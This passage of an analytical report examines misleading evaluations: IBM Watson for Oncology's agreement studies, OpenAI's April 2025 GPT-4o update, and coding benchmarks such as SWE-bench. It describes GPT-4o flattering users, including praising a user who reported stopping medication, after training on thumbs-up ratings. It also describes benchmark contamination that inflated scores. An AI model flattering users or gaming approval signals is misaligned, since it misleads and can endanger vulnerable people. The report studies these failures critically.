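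Norden blamed much of the trouble on the training. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using cases that doctors and engineers had invented. They used 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. In 2016, IBM had paid $2.6 billion for the analytics company Truven, one of several health acquisitions, for access to 100 million patient records. Watson Health employed 7,000 people. Little of IBM's large resource advantage had reached the part of the product that chose a treatment.

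There can be good reasons to train such a system on invented cases. MSK said that Watson was first trained on real cases, in 2014, and that IBM then judged invented ones more suitable. MSK explained that old records reflect old standards of care, and that invented cases can cover a wider range of treatments. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford medical researcher, told STAT that he would want to see validation that the cases resembled real patients. Customers who did not know the cases were invented had little reason to ask for such validation. As late as 2018, John Kelly, an IBM senior vice president, said that Watson had taken in all of MSK's data on "historic patients and results".

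### What the agreement studies measured

IBM's main scientific evidence for Watson for Oncology was a series of concordance studies. Researchers entered patients' details into Watson and compared its advice with the choice of the hospital's own doctors, usually a tumour board (a group of specialists who discuss each case together). The concordance rate is the share of patients for whom the two agreed. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects results from several countries:

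| Where | Breast | Lung | Colon | Rectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96.4% | 81.0% | 92.7% |
| Thailand 2017, past cases | 70% | 93% | 90% | 94% |
| Thailand 2017, new cases | 72% | 87% | 95% | 76% |
| China | 79.0% | 96.9% | – | – |

The two rows for Thailand come from a study of 590 patients with nine kinds of cancer. Overall agreement was 81% for past cases and 80% for new ones. At Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% agreement across 250 patients, but only 72% for stage II rectal cancer. At a hospital in Copenhagen, agreement was about 33%, and the hospital decided not to adopt Watson. The study was unpublished as of 2017.

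The definition of agreement was generous. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted Watson and the doctors as agreeing if the doctors' choice was in either Watson's "Recommended" or its "For consideration" category. If Watson put four of eight possible treatments in those two categories, a doctor who picked one of the eight at random would agree with it half the time.

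Even with a strict definition, agreement does not show that patients benefit. Suppose Watson and a hospital's specialists agree about 90 patients out of 100. Those 90 will get the same treatment with or without Watson, so any improvement must come from the other ten. Watson may be right about all ten, five or none of them, so following its advice could help ten patients, make no difference on balance or harm ten. The agreement rate would be 90% in every case. For the same reason, the Danish result does not show that Watson was wrong about two-thirds of the patients.

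The agreement rates measured how closely a hospital's practice resembled MSK's. Doctors in Copenhagen thought Watson relied too heavily on American studies. In China the main reason for disagreement was cost, and a group in South Korea reported that the national insurance system did not cover the breast cancer treatment Watson recommended most often. A hospital could also raise its agreement rate by adding its own preferences to Watson. Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok added local guidelines, and its doctors then saw little point in a system that repeated their own advice.

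Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, looked back at stomach cancer patients' prognosis as well as at agreement between Watson and the team. Studying prognosis comes closer to the right question, but differences in prognosis are hard to interpret because doctors often depart from standard treatment when a patient is frail or cannot afford it, and those patients may do worse regardless of what anyone recommends.

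Even if Watson's advice was no better than a specialist's, it could have saved doctors time and brought expertise to hospitals that lacked it. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India said that his board of 20 doctors could discuss only about one case in six, and Watson gave similar advice in seconds. A hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, and advice resembling that of MSK's doctors could be a great improvement for its patients. But MSK had stressed that the treating physician's judgement was the safeguard against bad advice, and nobody at this hospital had the training to notice a bad recommendation like the one for bevacizumab. Finding out whether its patients benefited would have required comparing their outcomes with those of similar patients treated without Watson.

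### Why the belief lasted

Hospitals also gained from Watson's reputation. A doctor at Jupiter, a Florida hospital, told IBM that the hospital had bought Watson "for marketing" and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision, but couldn't use it for most cases. Some customers also misunderstood what they had bought. Jupiter's head of thoracic oncology described Watson to patients as a worldwide consultation, and the chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group thought it held information on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer. Both overestimated the evidence behind Watson's advice, and IBM's marketing encouraged this.

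People then began to treat agreement rates as proof that the treatments worked. Cancer Health wrote that studies presented at a 2017 oncology conference had shown Watson could create "effective treatment regimens". Most researchers who could have corrected this impression had a connection to the product. When STAT first investigated, all but one of the studies came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both. There was also a selection effect, because hospitals that found low agreement, as Copenhagen did, had little reason to become customers and publish more studies.

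Once IBM was selling Watson for Oncology, it had less reason to run a better study. Norden told his colleagues that the concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", and that demanding customers would want forward-looking evidence on costs, quality and compliance with guidelines. He thought the current system was unlikely to improve any of these. But with IBM already selling it worldwide, he warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best and have serious adverse business consequences at worst". A bad result before launch would have delayed the product, but by 2017 it could have driven away existing customers and damaged the whole Watson brand's reputation, which IBM was relying on to reverse 21 consecutive quarters of falling revenue.

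Norden publicly argued that IBM should not have had to run a clinical trial before selling Watson. He compared Watson to a parachute, whose value is obvious without a randomised trial. The comparison fails because people who jump without a parachute will almost certainly die, whereas Watson's users were mostly doctors who already had a treatment in mind.

The contracts also gave both sides reasons to continue. Dinsmore quotes a provision under which IBM would have received about a third of the value MD Anderson derived from Watson, and at least $450,000 a month, once the pilot became fully operational. A donor had pledged $50 million to the hospital's project. Continuing may have been an example of escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a struggling project because one has already invested in it, although the people involved could also point to real progress.

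IBM often answered criticism by pointing to improvement. In 2017 its executives said Watson for Oncology was in its infancy but improving rapidly, and would cover 12 cancers by the end of the year. When STAT published the internal documents in 2018, IBM replied that it had made 11 software releases in the past year, some of which added national treatment guidelines. It also called the documents an out-of-date snapshot, according to HealthExec. The new guidelines may well have fixed some faults, since Norden had suggested basing the advice on standard guidelines. But if the new releases made old complaints obsolete, the old agreement studies were obsolete too. When STAT first investigated, IBM had no completed study of patient outcomes for any version.

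Probably not everyone at IBM believed the company's claims. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, said in June 2017 that doctors would revolt if she took Watson away. Some users were enthusiastic, so she may have been generalising sincerely from the customers she heard from. Kelly's statement in April 2018 that the product was "going fabulously" is harder to explain as ignorance, because the critical slides had circulated among Watson Health's managers nine months earlier. STAT counted just over 50 hospitals with agreements to use Watson for Oncology in September 2017, and by July 2018 IBM was claiming 230.

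In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The sale is evidence that the business fell short of IBM's hopes, but only weak evidence about the medical value of its products, since companies also sell useful businesses that earn too little.

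## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: good test results against testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The update had done well in tests and in a trial with users, but some of OpenAI's testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company weighed the good results against the testers' doubts.

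The fault was sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more serious case, in which ChatGPT praised a user for speaking so clearly after the user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

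OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### Four kinds of review

OpenAI describes four kinds of review before a release. The table adds what each found in April.

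| Review | What it examined | Could it block a launch? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, on fixed datasets | Not described as blocking | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff | Not described as blocking | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Yes | High scores |
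| Small A/B tests | Users' ratings, preferences and usage | Not described as blocking | Users liked it |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed many candidates down to the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Only the safety evaluations had launch-blocking criteria, which are conditions set before testing that a model must meet to be released. These evaluations were poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because a person who enjoys being flattered is not a malicious user. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but used them more to track progress than to stop launches.

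OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, even though it had instructed its models not to be sycophantic in the Model Spec, its published guide to how they should behave. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

### How separate improvements combined

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies with high scores more likely. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has relative to the others.

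The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest reply one point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes favours the flattering reply by 0.4 points. The honest reply still scores 0.6 points higher with any one change, but with all three the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented, and not all of OpenAI's changes were reward signals, but testing each change alone could miss a problem of this kind.

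OpenAI did also evaluate the combined model. Its mistake was that none of the evaluations measured the behaviour that had changed.

The exact cause is less certain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. Georgetown Law notes that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, pointed to the system prompt used at launch. The prompt may have contributed, since OpenAI says that a change to it quickly reduced much of the harm. But OpenAI then replaced the whole model, which suggests that a better prompt was not enough.

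### Why the A/B test counted the fault as an improvement

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and return visits all depend on whether people like the model. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will score higher on all three, so the test could have caught a version that annoyed users but not one that flattered them too much.

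A bigger trial would have made the result more misleading. Suppose users approve of 60% of the old version's replies and 64% of the new version's, and flattery accounts for the whole difference. With 1,000 ratings per version, the margin of error on that difference is about four points, so a cautious company might hesitate. With 100,000, it is about 0.4 points. The company could then be almost certain, correctly, that users preferred the new version, but it would have learned nothing about whether the new version was better for them.

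The test was also too similar to the training. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a good thumbs-up rate was weak evidence that it had improved in any other way. The same concern applies to LMArena scores when developers train on LMArena data.

Averages also hide what happens to a few people. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. A trial of 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to affect the average even if the new version was very bad for them. Some harm also takes time to develop. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

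The old version was also a doubtful standard of comparison. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were too sycophantic (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025). According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of those updates, and OpenAI kept it to avoid losing its gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, a version that flattered people no more than GG did might still not have been ready.

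The complaints after release do not prove that the A/B test measured preferences wrongly. They came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may be unusual, so most people may still have preferred HH. The company has not published the trial's numbers.

### The choice, and how clear the warning was

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update, despite its good test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' spot checks.

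Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

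Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But the difference affects how one judges the decision, because a company can test for a specific fault more easily than it can act on vague unease. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the release and what the company had known beforehand.

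It is also unclear how much the decision was due to overconfidence and how much to commercial interest. OpenAI says it expected the update to be fairly subtle, which suggests a sincere misjudgement. But daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team, and The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* says management overrode the warning because engagement took priority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the metrics outweighed the warning, but not what the decision-makers thought the metrics proved. The two explanations can overlap, because a company that judges its product by return visits may sincerely take more visits as proof of a better product.

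### What the testers' unease was worth

The testers' doubts were harder to weigh before the release than they are in hindsight, because people who spend days with a new model will often find something they dislike, and almost any change of tone will bother somebody. When OpenAI introduced the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder. If a company cancelled every update that felt wrong to a tester, it might release very few.

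The testers' unease deserved more weight if they rarely had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI has not published how often they did. If, for example, one update in ten had a serious fault, and testers expressed doubts about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the good ones, they would doubt 8 faulty updates and 27 good ones out of every 100. About three in four of their doubts would be false alarms, but an update they doubted would still have a 23% chance of a serious fault, compared with 10% for updates overall.

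A good A/B result would normally lower that figure again. Here it could do so only for faults that users dislike, so it didn't address the concern about excessive validation, which users may like.

A 23% chance of a serious fault is a good reason to spend a few more days on an update, though a weak reason to abandon it. ChatGPT already had a working model, so a delay would only have made users wait longer for the improvements. On these invented numbers, a delay that was certain to reveal the fault would be worthwhile if it did less than 23% as much harm as a bad release.

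OpenAI could have started by asking the uneasy testers for examples. It could then have used them to write a few hundred prompts containing poor business plans, false claims and risky personal decisions, given the prompts to both versions, and counted how often each approved. If approval of bad ideas had risen from 10% to 25% on 200 prompts, the difference would have been about four times its standard error, far too large to be explained by chance. Some prompts could have asked the same factual question with and without the user's own opinion, since under the Model Spec the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Georgetown Law links to two public sets of sycophancy tests that could have saved some of this work.

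OpenAI could also have graded a random sample of the replies in the A/B test for flattery. It later did something similar with GPT-5, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests sycophancy was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. A/B tests could therefore detect the fault that OpenAI had missed in April, once it measured sycophancy directly. Neither test would have shown how months of flattery affect a vulnerable person, but either could have shown OpenAI that the testers had noticed a real problem.

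### Reports of shortened testing

In July 2024, the Washington Post had already reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week before the original launch of GPT-4o that May. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper.

OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week had been enough to complete them but was "just not the best way to do it". He also said that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was sensible, because the company could keep its launch date without persuading itself that the newest version was safe. OpenAI's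 *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which sets out the risk assessment, did not appear until August, about three months after the launch.

According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that a current tester called the shorter testing reckless. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

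The number of days spent on testing is a crude measure of its quality, since automated tests can do in hours what people once did in weeks. These reports also mainly concern dangers such as biological weapons. They are weak evidence about why OpenAI missed the sycophancy, because extra weeks of the same tests would not have revealed it. A tight schedule may still matter if it discourages people from adding a test when a colleague raises a doubt.

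### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour issues such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to spot checks, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

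In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged for independent verification. The GPT-5 system card of that August was an advance because it included sycophancy results. On a test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the improvement might partly reflect what that scoring method rewards, a problem similar to the one with thumbs-up ratings in April. OpenAI did not state in the card what score would have stopped the release.

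Outside research supports the claim that the models improved. A study by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, saying that few people still used it. By then a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users. The lawsuits cannot be blamed simply on the April update, which was available for only a few days.

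It is harder to tell whether a bad sycophancy result would now block a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026) cover ChatGPT's default models from May and August 2026, and neither lists a section on sycophancy in its contents pages. Both report tests of emotional reliance, a related problem, and OpenAI may test for sycophancy without publishing the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process", but as a safeguard before internal use of a model with dangerous hacking skills.

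OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2026, when it released GPT-5.6 Sol, to the one it made in April 2025. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the new model's replies broke OpenAI's safety policies, a statistically significant increase from 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway. The company said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments and would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

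The online evidence was better this time because OpenAI had looked for bad replies as well as signs that users were happy. But serious conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary use, so an online experiment could miss a real increase in bad replies unless the experiment was very large. The card does not give the experiment's size, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reassuring result was strong enough to outweigh the warning.

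## Coding benchmarks compared with maintainers' and developers' experience

OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update measured whether people liked the model, but not whether it was good for them. In programming, researchers can measure more than test scores. They can also check whether a project's maintainers would accept AI-written code, how long the work took, and how much finished software was produced, and these measures often give conflicting results.

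### How SWE-bench grades a code change

The best-known coding scores come from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on a reported issue, such as a bug, that a programmer resolved with a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code). The AI model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change.

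Two sets of hidden tests then check the change. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass if the model has resolved the issue. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, so a failure there means the change broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Using existing tests makes grading easy and consistent, but programmers wrote those tests to check one particular solution. A different solution may fail them even though it is correct, or pass them despite an error that nobody thought to test for.

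OpenAI tried to remove unfair problems in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard score for developers to report when they released a model.

### What OpenAI's audits found

By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the models or in the benchmark. The company picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

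The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the model was not given. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for things outside the stated task. One of these problems came from a pull request that fixed three bugs. The problem describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

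The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which a strong model kept failing and which were therefore the most likely to have unfair tests. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Auditing o3's failures was also more likely to reveal overly strict tests, which reject good solutions, than overly weak ones, which accept bad solutions. Most of the overly weak tests would be among the problems that o3 had solved.

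Strict tests make models look worse than they are. If the 82 faulty problems were all impossible, a perfect programmer would score only 83.6%. However, OpenAI also found evidence that scores were too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about that parameter from the project's later release notes.

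OpenAI looked for more of this contamination (benchmark answers in the training data) by having GPT-5 question three models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, about every problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some problems. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

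OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and two separate reviews then checked them. In one, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. In the other, human engineers, five to each task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would add to these counts.

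This second audit also covered weak tests, which engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the share that the AI reviewers found. Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with an 80.3% pass rate has passed 587 tasks, but by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound. At least 56 of its passes must therefore have been on broken tasks, whether through weak tests, memorization or a good guess at an unstated requirement.

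Some errors can therefore lower a coding score while others raise it. There is no reason to expect them to cancel out, and auditing the tests alone isn't enough to determine what the score should have been.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A more direct check is to ask a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (METR, 2026). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the automated tests. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

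Maintainers can disagree with one another or with their own earlier decisions. METR measured this by including 47 of the original human-written changes without identifying them. The projects had accepted all 47, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

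On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automated test scores. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR left out of its confidence intervals. The adjusted score for the model with a 34% acceptance rate might therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human changes, since their own projects contain them. That would have made the baseline too high and the AI models' adjusted scores too low.

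Maintainers rejected many changes for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style that didn't follow the project's standards. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models. Other changes broke unrelated code or did not resolve the issue, even though they passed every test. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was likely to miss these faults because it sampled from a model's failures.

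METR's maintainers found much less evidence of overly strict tests than OpenAI's audit did. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. This doesn't really contradict the audit, because the 27 issues were not a random sample, and with so few issues the true share could be as high as 19%. An unfair test also causes a wrong rejection only when a model writes a correct solution that fails it.

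METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write, and this helped the models. But the models were at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Its results are best read as an estimate of what happens if an organisation uses an agent's first attempt unchanged.

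The difference matters for forecasts as well as for releases. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. On these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR considers the evidence for a large gap strong, but it found only weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was improving more slowly than the test scores. The difference in trend was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release.

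In a much smaller comparison from 2025, METR's own staff, rather than maintainers, reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Those tasks were also far harder, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The two studies differ too much to show whether models improved in between, and neither covers the models developers use now.

### How developers misjudged their own speed

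Accepted code may still take longer to produce with AI than without it. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers of major open-source projects took part in a randomised trial to test this. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer; METR, 2026). After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

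This is overestimation in Moore and Healy's sense, and experience barely reduced it. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once. She knows how long it took with AI but has to guess how long it would have taken without it, and nothing in her ordinary work corrects the guess. According to Fortune, the result surprised the researchers.

At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. From those scores alone, a manager would reasonably have expected the tools to save time. The later finding that maintainers would reject many changes that pass the tests makes the slowdown a little less surprising, because someone has to read and repair the code.

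The trial was good evidence about a particular group of people using the tools of early 2025. METR (2025) was concerned that readers would conclude that AI tools were not useful in general. Its other research had recently found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. The slowdown result is also old now and should not be used to estimate how AI affects developers' speed today.

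### What changed with newer tools

METR started a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had moved to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

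Both intervals include zero effect, but METR was more worried about which developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

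A trial can miss a large time saving if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but 2 hours each with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a saving of 64%. If he submits only the first eight, the trial will find no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

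METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound, and that developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. This seems right, because the developers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence that the tools had become more useful, but they may also have refused because they enjoyed using them. The first trial also showed that developers can be wrong about how much time they save.

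Surveys have the same weakness. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ greatly. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data that would have taken days by hand. If she would not have built it without AI, the days saved overstate what she gained.

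O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that the surveyed workers estimated the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times. In the 2025 trial, developers believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed, but their actual speed was about 0.84 times normal, so they had overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's answers were off by as much, a reported gain of 1.4 times would be no gain, while a reported gain of 2 times would be a gain of about 1.3 times. Nobody knows whether the error is that large now. It could well be smaller, because people notice a saving of many hours more easily than a saving of a few minutes.

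### More code, but how much more software?

Another approach is to count what people produce instead of relying on their impressions. O'Reilly reports that CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code, analysed 28 million runs of this process. The number of runs rose by 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main branch (the shared version of the code, from which teams usually release) fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years.

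These numbers suggest that writing code was not the only thing holding teams back. If a team writes twice as much code but has the same number of reviewers, much of the extra code will wait for review. However, the 59% may be an average raised by a few very active teams, in which case it isn't directly comparable with the median team's figure. CircleCI also has a commercial interest in persuading companies that testing and delivery are their bottleneck.

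Activity on the main branch is also an imperfect measure of value, because a single change can be a small fix or months of work. Still, a developer who judged a coding tool by the number of runs would rate it much higher than one who looked at what reached the main branch.

### How the mix of tasks changes the error rate

Even if every test were fair, a benchmark's average score could differ from an organisation's experience because the organisation does some tasks more often than others. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models this effect, which arises because AI systems' abilities are uneven, or "jagged".

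Let eᵢ be the model's error rate on tasks of type i, wᵢ the weight that the benchmark gives them, and uᵢ their share of the organisation's work. The weights add up to 1, and so do the shares. Then

benchmark error = Σ wᵢeᵢ

error in use = Σ uᵢeᵢ

The organisation's error rate minus the benchmark's is Σ (uᵢ − wᵢ)eᵢ. This is positive when the organisation's work gives more weight than the benchmark to the tasks that the model does badly. If the benchmark weights every type equally, this means that usage and error rates are positively correlated.

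The following numbers are invented to illustrate the model. Two companies use the same AI system for four types of programming task.

| Task type | Error rate | Benchmark weight | Share of company A's work | Share of company B's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bug fixes | 2% | 25% | 10% | 60% |
| Writing tests | 4% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| New features | 6% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Changes to old, undocumented code | 28% | 25% | 60% | 10% |
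| **Overall error rate** | | **10%** | **18.6%** | **5.4%** |

Company A's error rate is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.6 × 28 = 18.6%, nearly twice the benchmark's figure. Company B's is 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 28 = 5.4%, about half the benchmark's figure. Both companies use the same system, with the same error rate in each category, but the proportion of work in each category differs.

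The mix can also change which system is better. Suppose a rival system has an error rate of 12% on all four types. Its error rate would be higher than the first system's on the benchmark (12% against 10%) but lower at company A (12% against 18.6%). Private testing on LMArena could place a model too high on the leaderboard. Here the benchmark ranking is accurate, but company A would still choose the wrong system if it relied on it.

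Gans argues that knowing its mix of tasks helps an organisation decide where to spend money on reliability. If engineers halve the error rate on old, undocumented code, the benchmark error rate falls by 3.5 percentage points, company A's by 8.4 and company B's by 1.4. Company A could more cheaply leave that work to people and use the system only for the rest, where the error rate would be 4.5%.

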